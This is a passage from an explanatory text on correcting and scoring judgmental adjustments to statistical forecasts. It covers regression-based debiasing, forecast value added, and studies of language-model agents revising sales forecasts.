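But a trend can break even when no one has identified a mechanism that will end it. British death rates fell more slowly after 2011, and American fertility fell after 2007. Both changes broke long-standing patterns, and researchers still disagree about the causes. A forecaster in 2010 could hardly have named them. Forecasts in such cases should put a wide range around the trend, as the Japanese extrapolation tried to do with its 90% interval of 87.6 to 94.2 years.

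Forecasting a return to normal can also be sound without a detailed mechanism if the series has returned to normal before. American mortality improvement has moved back past its long-run average after every fast or slow period since 1936, which supports an end-point near that average. Spending on AI had no comparable history in 2022. American fertility has recovered twice, after 1936 and after 1976, each time following a decline about as long as the present one. This lends some support to the rebound the trustees expect, although there is less sign of postponed births this time.

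## Correcting and scoring adjustments

Forecasters who usually get the direction of an adjustment right but its size wrong can improve their forecasts by averaging them with the baseline, or by using past errors to work out how much of an adjustment to keep. The second method requires a record of earlier forecasts, which many forecasters don't have.

### Averaging the model and the manager

Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, compared statistical models with managers in five business forecasting situations. Combining the two always worked better than using either alone. It raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast explains, by an average of 0.09 over the better of the two, an improvement of 16%. Their rule of thumb was to weight model and manager equally. According to Feddersen, the managers' forecasts were about as accurate as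 the models' and explained a quarter of the variation the models missed.

Armstrong and Collopy collected similar tests. Averaging reduced the error by 7% for monthly series that people had extended by eye, by 5% for the earnings of 96 firms, and by 16% for warehouse planners forecasting one day ahead. These gains are relative to the typical error of the forecasts being averaged, and would be smaller relative to the better forecast. The gain for the monthly series shrank for months further ahead, from 9% for the first six months to 6% for months 13 to 18.

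A fixed rule is useful because people are poor at choosing the weights themselves. In an experiment by Lim and O'Connor, participants relied too heavily on their own forecasts even when the software showed them how accurate each source had been. American states that used formal procedures to combine revenue forecasts also produced more accurate forecasts than states that weighted them subjectively.

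If the manager has already seen and changed the model's forecast, averaging the two simply halves the change.

### Keeping part of an adjustment

A company can keep any fixed share k of an adjustment a:

corrected forecast = baseline + k × a

By the break-even rule, the smaller adjustment reduces the error when d ÷ a is more than k ÷ 2. With k = ½, the true deviation only needs to exceed a quarter of the original adjustment. However, if the original adjustment was exactly right, halving it loses half the benefit.

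Shrinking adjustments suits experts who revise forecasts in the right direction but too far. Armstrong and Collopy describe a 1986 study of arts performances in which experts revised a model's forecasts in the right direction for 12 of 15 performances, but by so much that accuracy didn't improve on average.

Past forecasts can show how much to keep. The forecaster regresses the deviation from the baseline on the adjustment:

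d = α + β × a

Here β is the share of the adjustment to keep, and α corrects for outcomes that tend to be above or below the baseline regardless of the adjustment. Suppose a planner has raised five forecasts. The figures below are percentages of the baseline.

| Adjustment | Outcome minus baseline | Error of adjusted forecast | Corrected adjustment | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
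| +10 | +8 | +2 | +6 | −2 |
| +20 | +7 | +13 | +11 | +4 |
| +30 | +20 | +10 | +16 | −4 |
| +40 | +17 | +23 | +21 | +4 |
| +50 | +28 | +22 | +26 | −2 |

The regression gives α = 1 and β = 0.5. The next time this planner raises a forecast by 24%, the corrected increase is 1 + 0.5 × 24 = 13%. In the table, the correction cuts the mean absolute error from 14 to 3.2 points, but this overstates the benefit because the formula comes from the same five cases. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for β runs from about 0.07 to 0.93, so the planner can conclude little more than that the increases were too large.

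For end-point multipliers, the same regression works better in logs. With α = 0 and β = 0.5, a multiplier of 0.6 becomes 0.6^0.5, or 0.77.

### How the corrections performed

Fildes and colleagues tested both corrections on data from their four supply-chain companies. They fitted regressions to roughly the first 80% of the data, separately for each company and for increases and cuts, and applied them to the rest. Their regressions predict sales from the baseline and the adjustment, so they can also correct a faulty baseline. The table gives mean absolute percentage errors for the later data.

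| | Baseline | Planners' forecast | Half the adjustment | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 32.3% | 42.5% | 38.1% | 32.9% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 52.6% | 29.8% | 49.3% | 28.6% |
| Retailer, raised | 30.3% | 47.7% | 38.5% | 27.4% |
| Retailer, lowered | 35.2% | 23.6% | 27.8% | 18.9% |

The regression's forecasts were more accurate than the planners' in every row of the table. When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast, the regression only removed the error they had added, since the statistical baseline was just as accurate as the corrected forecast. When they lowered one, there was little to correct. The regression helped the retailer most, no doubt partly because it could also correct a poor baseline.

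Halving the adjustments made forecasts more accurate for increases but less accurate for cuts, so a company should not apply one fraction to both. However, the 49.3% error for the manufacturers' cuts is suspect, because the average of two forecasts can't have a larger mean absolute error than the average of their errors, which is 41.2% here. Either the researchers excluded different extreme cases from each column or the figure is a mistake. Halving did rather well in the typical case, with a median error of 18.1% on the manufacturers' increases, against 21.0% for the baseline and 21.7% for the planners.

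The size of the benefit depends on how biased the forecasters are. At the pharmaceutical company, a regression on the final forecast explained at most 2.5% of the variation in the errors of adjusted forecasts. For upward adjustments in one of the retailer's product groups, it explained 45%. The retailer's forecasters also tended to repeat their mistakes. When they raised a forecast, more than half of the previous week's error typically carried over into the new one. Armstrong and Collopy describe a simple remedy, which is to add half of the latest error to the next forecast.

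*Forecast value added in demand planning* gives broader support for correcting adjustments for bias, as debiasing improved the adjusted forecasts it studied. A 2023 version of the study, quoted by Doherty (2024) in *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added*, found that planners' behaviour was predictable. One adjustment tended to prompt another, mostly in the same direction. This is encouraging, because a formula can only remove errors that follow a pattern. Least squares may not be the best way to find that pattern, though. In *Removing Systematic Bias from Demand Forecasts*, Utley (2011) got better results from mathematical programming, using data from a single service operation.

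Fildes and colleagues warn that automatic corrections can discourage forecasters, who may put less effort into judgements that software will change. Forecasters may also try to pre-empt the software. A planner who knows that it halves every increase can enter a 40% increase to get 20%. Biases also change, for instance after training, so someone has to re-estimate the formula from time to time.

### Reasons, limits and separate effects

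Other remedies come before the adjustment and are meant to improve it. Asking for a written reason has the best experimental support, since Goodwin's participants made far fewer needless changes when they had to choose a reason from a list. According to Feddersen's review, the requirement left beneficial adjustments largely intact.

Evidence from companies is missing. None of the datasets in the 2023 study that Doherty quotes included documented reasons for adjustments. At the four supply-chain companies, staff kept notes that were too patchy to explain their past adjustments. Fildes and colleagues suggest a standard list of reasons, which takes less effort than free text and lets a company compare the results for promotions with those for price changes.

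Limits on small changes have weaker support. Cancelling the smaller half of adjustments made the manufacturers' forecasts worse in the hold-out test and improved the retailer's increases only slightly. Feddersen describes a 2011 experiment by Goodwin and others in which restrictive software led people to make larger and more harmful adjustments. If a system rejects changes below 10%, a planner who wants to add 6% may well enter 10%. Guidance about when to adjust worked better than a ban. To save time, a company could ask planners to review fewer products but still let them make small changes to those.

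Estimating effects separately seems to help when the forecaster knows what the effects are. With Edmundson's 1990 software, people identified a series' trend and seasonal pattern one at a time. Their forecasts were much better than those from unaided judgement, although reviewers disagree about whether they beat statistical methods (Armstrong and Collopy) or only matched them (Feddersen). Marmier and Cheikhrouhou had experts sort events into types, such as temporary effects and changes of trend, before estimating them. The resulting forecasts were significantly better than purely statistical ones.

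In Feddersen's experiment, online workers reviewed two-week sales forecasts for Walmart food products and earned a bonus for improving them. The forecasts came from Prophet, a program that adds together a trend, weekly and yearly cycles, and the effects of events. One group saw only the forecast, another also saw its parts, and a third could redraw the parts. Seeing the parts reduced harmful adjustments, but being able to redraw them led to the worst adjustments. People were happiest when they saw only the forecast. The workers had no inside knowledge of the products, so they had little to contribute by changing a weekly cycle. But a planner who knows that a new customer will order 20 units a month can enter that as a separate effect.

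Where possible, the statistical model should estimate an event's effect itself. Fahimnia and colleagues cite an experiment by De Baets and Harvey in which forecasters received baselines that already included the effects of promotions. This almost eliminated their bias and cut their random error by 20%. But Fahimnia and colleagues also cite a study in which forecasters misread such baselines and adjusted too much. The software should therefore show which events the baseline includes.

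### Language models as adjusters

*Human vs Large Language Models* (Abolghasemi, Ganbold and Rotaru, 2023) compared the retail forecasts of 123 people and five language models, all now long out of date. GPT-4 and Bing were about as accurate as the people, while GPT-3.5, Bard and Llama 2 were worse. Both people and models made larger errors during promotions, when judgement is supposed to help. A more advanced statistical forecast did not consistently improve the results of either.

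Recent systems give the language model a narrower job. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, researchers at the travel company Trip.com had an agent revise forecasts of daily ticket sales on one Chinese air route. Google's TimesFM supplied the baseline, which the agent could not overwrite. The agent looked up holidays and past sales, then multiplied, added to, capped or replaced the forecast for particular dates. It had to state its confidence in each change and was told to leave the forecast alone if the baseline already reflected the event.

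The researchers compared the result with the untouched baseline and with Prophet, which had holiday dates. The table gives mean absolute percentage errors.

| Forecast period in 2026 | Prophet | TimesFM alone | TimesFM with agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 days from 1 February | 83% | 131% | 22% |
| The nine days of Spring Festival within them | 156% | 263% | 33% |
| 126 days to 5 May | 27% | 38% | 19% |

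Ticket sales on this route fall sharply during Spring Festival, but TimesFM did not predict the fall. The agent found the matching days in the previous year's lunar calendar and used the sales from those days as its forecast.

Over the 126 days, the agent's mean absolute error was 186, against 183 for Prophet and 260 for TimesFM alone. Percentage errors favour the agent more because holiday sales are low, so the same miss is a larger percentage of them. On the 106 ordinary days, the reported errors imply an average miss of about 205 for the agent, 204 for TimesFM and 153 for Prophet. The agent's whole gain over TimesFM therefore came from the 20 holiday days, and a better baseline would have improved the forecasts more on the other days.

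The agent could also store lessons from past errors. Over two ordinary weeks, access to these notes raised the error of the first forecast from 12.4% to 13.2% and lowered that of the second from 8.0% to 5.2%. The notes recorded that sales had been exceeding the baseline by a growing margin. Adding half of the latest error might have had much the same effect.

These are case studies of one route, and they lack useful comparisons with a planner and with a simple rule that copies last year's holiday sales. The second comparison would show whether the task needs a language model at all. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment that removed the language model from several forecasting systems and found that accuracy stayed the same or improved. Those systems used the language model differently, so the result may not apply to an agent that revises a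 baseline. The Trip.com system sets a good example by keeping the original forecast and logging a reason for every change.

### Keeping a record

Forecast value added is the usual name for scoring each step in a forecasting process. The forecaster calculates the error before and after a step, and the difference is what the step added. Michael Gilliland, whose 2010 book popularised the method, recommends starting with a naïve forecast, so that the statistical method is scored too.

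The calculation is impossible if an adjusted figure has replaced the baseline and nobody kept a copy. Researchers then have to guess the baseline. CFA Institute's *Benchmarking Judgmentally Adjusted Forecasts* (2017) summarises a study that tried to isolate the experts' contribution to International Monetary Fund forecasts of American growth, using a no-change forecast and the best available model as benchmarks. Saving a few numbers at the start is much easier. The record for the running example might look like this.

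| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and author | 1 January, year 0; name of the forecaster |
| Baseline | 130, 169, 220, 286, 371 |
| End-point | 223 in year five (m = 0.6), with an 80% range of 172 to 288 |
| Path | Linear multiplier: 0.92, 0.84, 0.76, 0.68, 0.60 |
| Reason | Too few customers and too little electricity for 30% growth |
| Would count against it | New connections to the grid keep pace with demand |

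When forecasters change a forecast, they should record the new version as a separate entry and keep the old one unchanged. Otherwise, a change made in year four will overwrite the earlier forecast, and the year-five score will measure only the revised one.

### Scoring the running example

Suppose the quantity turns out to be 185 in year three and 260 in year five.

| | Year three | Error | Year five | Error |
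|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 185 | | 260 | |
| No change from today | 100 | −85 | 100 | −160 |
| Baseline | 220 | +35 | 371 | +111 |
| Adjusted forecast, linear path | 167 | −18 | 223 | −37 |

The adjustment reduced the error by 17 units in year three and 74 in year five, but it was too large. The right multiplier for year five was 260 ÷ 371 = 0.70, so the forecaster cut the baseline by a third more than necessary. Half the adjustment would have given 297 in year five, which is 37 too high, and 193 in year three, which misses by only 8.

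The year-three error has two possible sources, the end-point and the path. To separate them, the forecaster recalculates year three with the correct end-point and the same kind of path. A linear path to 0.70 has a multiplier of 0.82 in year three, which gives a forecast of 180.

end-point error = forecast made − forecast with the correct end-point

path error = forecast with the correct end-point − outcome

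| Year three | Forecast made | With correct end-point | End-point error | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 167.0 | 180.2 | −13.2 | −4.8 |
| Geometric | 161.7 | 177.4 | −15.7 | −7.6 |

Nearly three-quarters of the linear forecast's error came from the end-point. The path error is negative for both paths, so growth slowed a little later than either path implied. But a path error of 4.8 units is under 3% of the outcome and far less than the ordinary fluctuation expected in mid-path, so it is not a good reason to choose a different path next time.

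### Learning from a few long forecasts

This success proves little about the forecaster's skill, because someone who tossed a coin to decide whether to raise or lower the forecast could easily have done as well. Suppose a skilled forecaster's adjustments improve 60% of forecasts and an unskilled one's improve 50%. After ten independent five-year forecasts, the usual 5% significance test would require at least nine successes, and the skilled forecaster has less than a 5% chance of getting that many. It would take about 150 forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

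Interim readings help, but they add less information than the same number of independent readings would. If the baseline's deviation follows the random walk described earlier, its values in years three and five have a correlation of 0.77, because both include the shocks from the first three years. Together, these two readings carry only about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. Scoring growth over separate intervals avoids the overlap.

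| Average growth per year | Outcome | Baseline | Adjusted forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today to year three | 22.8% | 30.0% | 18.6% |
| Year three to year five | 18.5% | 30.0% | 15.5% |

The adjusted forecast was closer in both intervals, which is slightly better evidence than the year-five result alone.

An interim reading is more useful for improving the forecast than for judging the forecaster. In year three the outcome of 185 was 14% above the geometric path's 162. The share of that gap (in logs) to carry through to year five is

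(h ÷ H) × t² ÷ variance at h

With the earlier values of s = 0.15 and t = 0.20, this is 0.6 × 0.04 ÷ 0.0414, or 58%. The year-five forecast rises from 223 to 241, about halfway to the eventual outcome. The forecaster should also check whether the reason for the adjustment still holds. If new grid connections have kept pace with demand, the case for a multiplier of 0.6 is weaker, whatever the latest figure is.

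A team can learn faster by pooling scores from many products or districts, though forecasts that depend on the same economy will tend to be wrong at the same time. In an excerpt from *Data Science for Supply Chain Forecasting*, Vandeput (2021) advises companies to measure value added over several forecast cycles, because anyone can be lucky. He also advises scoring business units separately when they have different information.

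### Criticisms of forecast value added

Doherty, who works for the supply-chain software company Lokad, accepts forecast value added as a one-off way of showing overconfident planners how they are doing, but opposes its continuous use. One of Doherty's main objections is that a more accurate forecast is not necessarily more profitable. In the running example, assume that a company orders exactly what it forecasts, and that each unit short costs £5 and each unit left over costs £1. The adjusted forecast for year three is more accurate than the baseline, but because it is too low, it costs the company £90, compared with £35 for the baseline.

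However, a company with those costs should order enough to have a five-in-six chance of meeting demand, rather than exactly what it forecasts. Given the uncertainty calculated earlier for year three, that means ordering 203 units on the adjusted forecast and 283 on the baseline. The surplus then costs £18 and £98 respectively, so the adjusted forecast is cheaper after all. A more accurate forecast therefore saves money when the company sets its safety margin separately. Fahimnia and colleagues also cite a 2010 study of pharmaceutical data in which adjustments improved accuracy and had a significant effect on stock and service levels.

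Greater accuracy can still cost more than it is worth. Gilliland gives the example of an analyst who reduces the error by one percentage point, which may not be worth the analyst's salary. Vandeput suggests weighting the errors so that planners concentrate on the most important products. A company can use the same saved forecasts to report both the size of the errors and their cost.

Doherty also argues that the method can't distinguish insight from luck. If the marketing department raises its forecast because of a new slogan and sales then rise, the slogan may not be the cause. This objection applies to any single forecast, but repeated forecasts overcome much of it. Gilliland discusses a consensus forecast that was worse than the forecast it replaced in 11 of 13 weeks. If the consensus meeting had no effect on accuracy, a record at least that bad would occur about 1% of the time, assuming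 the weeks are independent. Management can conclude that the meeting makes the forecast worse without knowing why.

Doherty concludes from the same argument that asking people to justify their overrides would be misguided, since nobody can test the justifications. That goes too far, because some justifications can be tested. Although a claim like "the slogan will raise sales" is hard to test, it is easy to check whether "the grid will connect at most 40 new sites by year five", whatever happens to the total.

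A sales department may also try to manipulate its score by making unnecessary changes to look useful. Arbitrary changes will generally reduce accuracy and show up in the score, but a department can honestly earn a good score that is still misleading if it adjusts only the forecasts that are obviously broken. Comparing every stage with the naïve forecast helps reveal when the real problem is the baseline. Doherty would rather spend the money on better automatic forecasts, and notes that the 50 best methods in a 2020 competition to forecast Walmart's sales all used machine learning. The contestants worked from historical data, so their success doesn't show that a model can replace a planner who knows that a large customer is about to leave.

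Another complaint is that a single number ignores uncertainty. Forecasters can address this by scoring their ranges too. In the running example, both outcomes fell inside the 80% ranges calculated earlier. Over many forecasts, about 80% of outcomes should fall inside their ranges.

A forecast that changes the outcome is harder to score. Suppose the company trusts the adjusted forecast and builds capacity for 167 units in year three. Customers want 185, but the company can sell only 167, so the forecast looks perfect. If it had trusted the baseline and built capacity for 220, it might have cut prices to fill the factory and sold 200. A warning can also prevent the outcome it predicts. If the forecast of an electricity shortage persuades a utility to build a power station, growth continues and the forecast looks wrong.

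A company can solve the capacity problem by scoring forecasts against demand instead of sales, which means also counting the orders it couldn't fill. For the power station, the forecaster can record the assumption ("no new generating capacity before year five") and, if it fails, score the forecast separately from those whose assumptions held. The forecaster has to write the assumption down beforehand, because afterwards it is too easy to find one that failed. The difficulty is greatest for a company forecasting its own sales and almost disappears for someone outside the industry, whose forecast nobody acts on.
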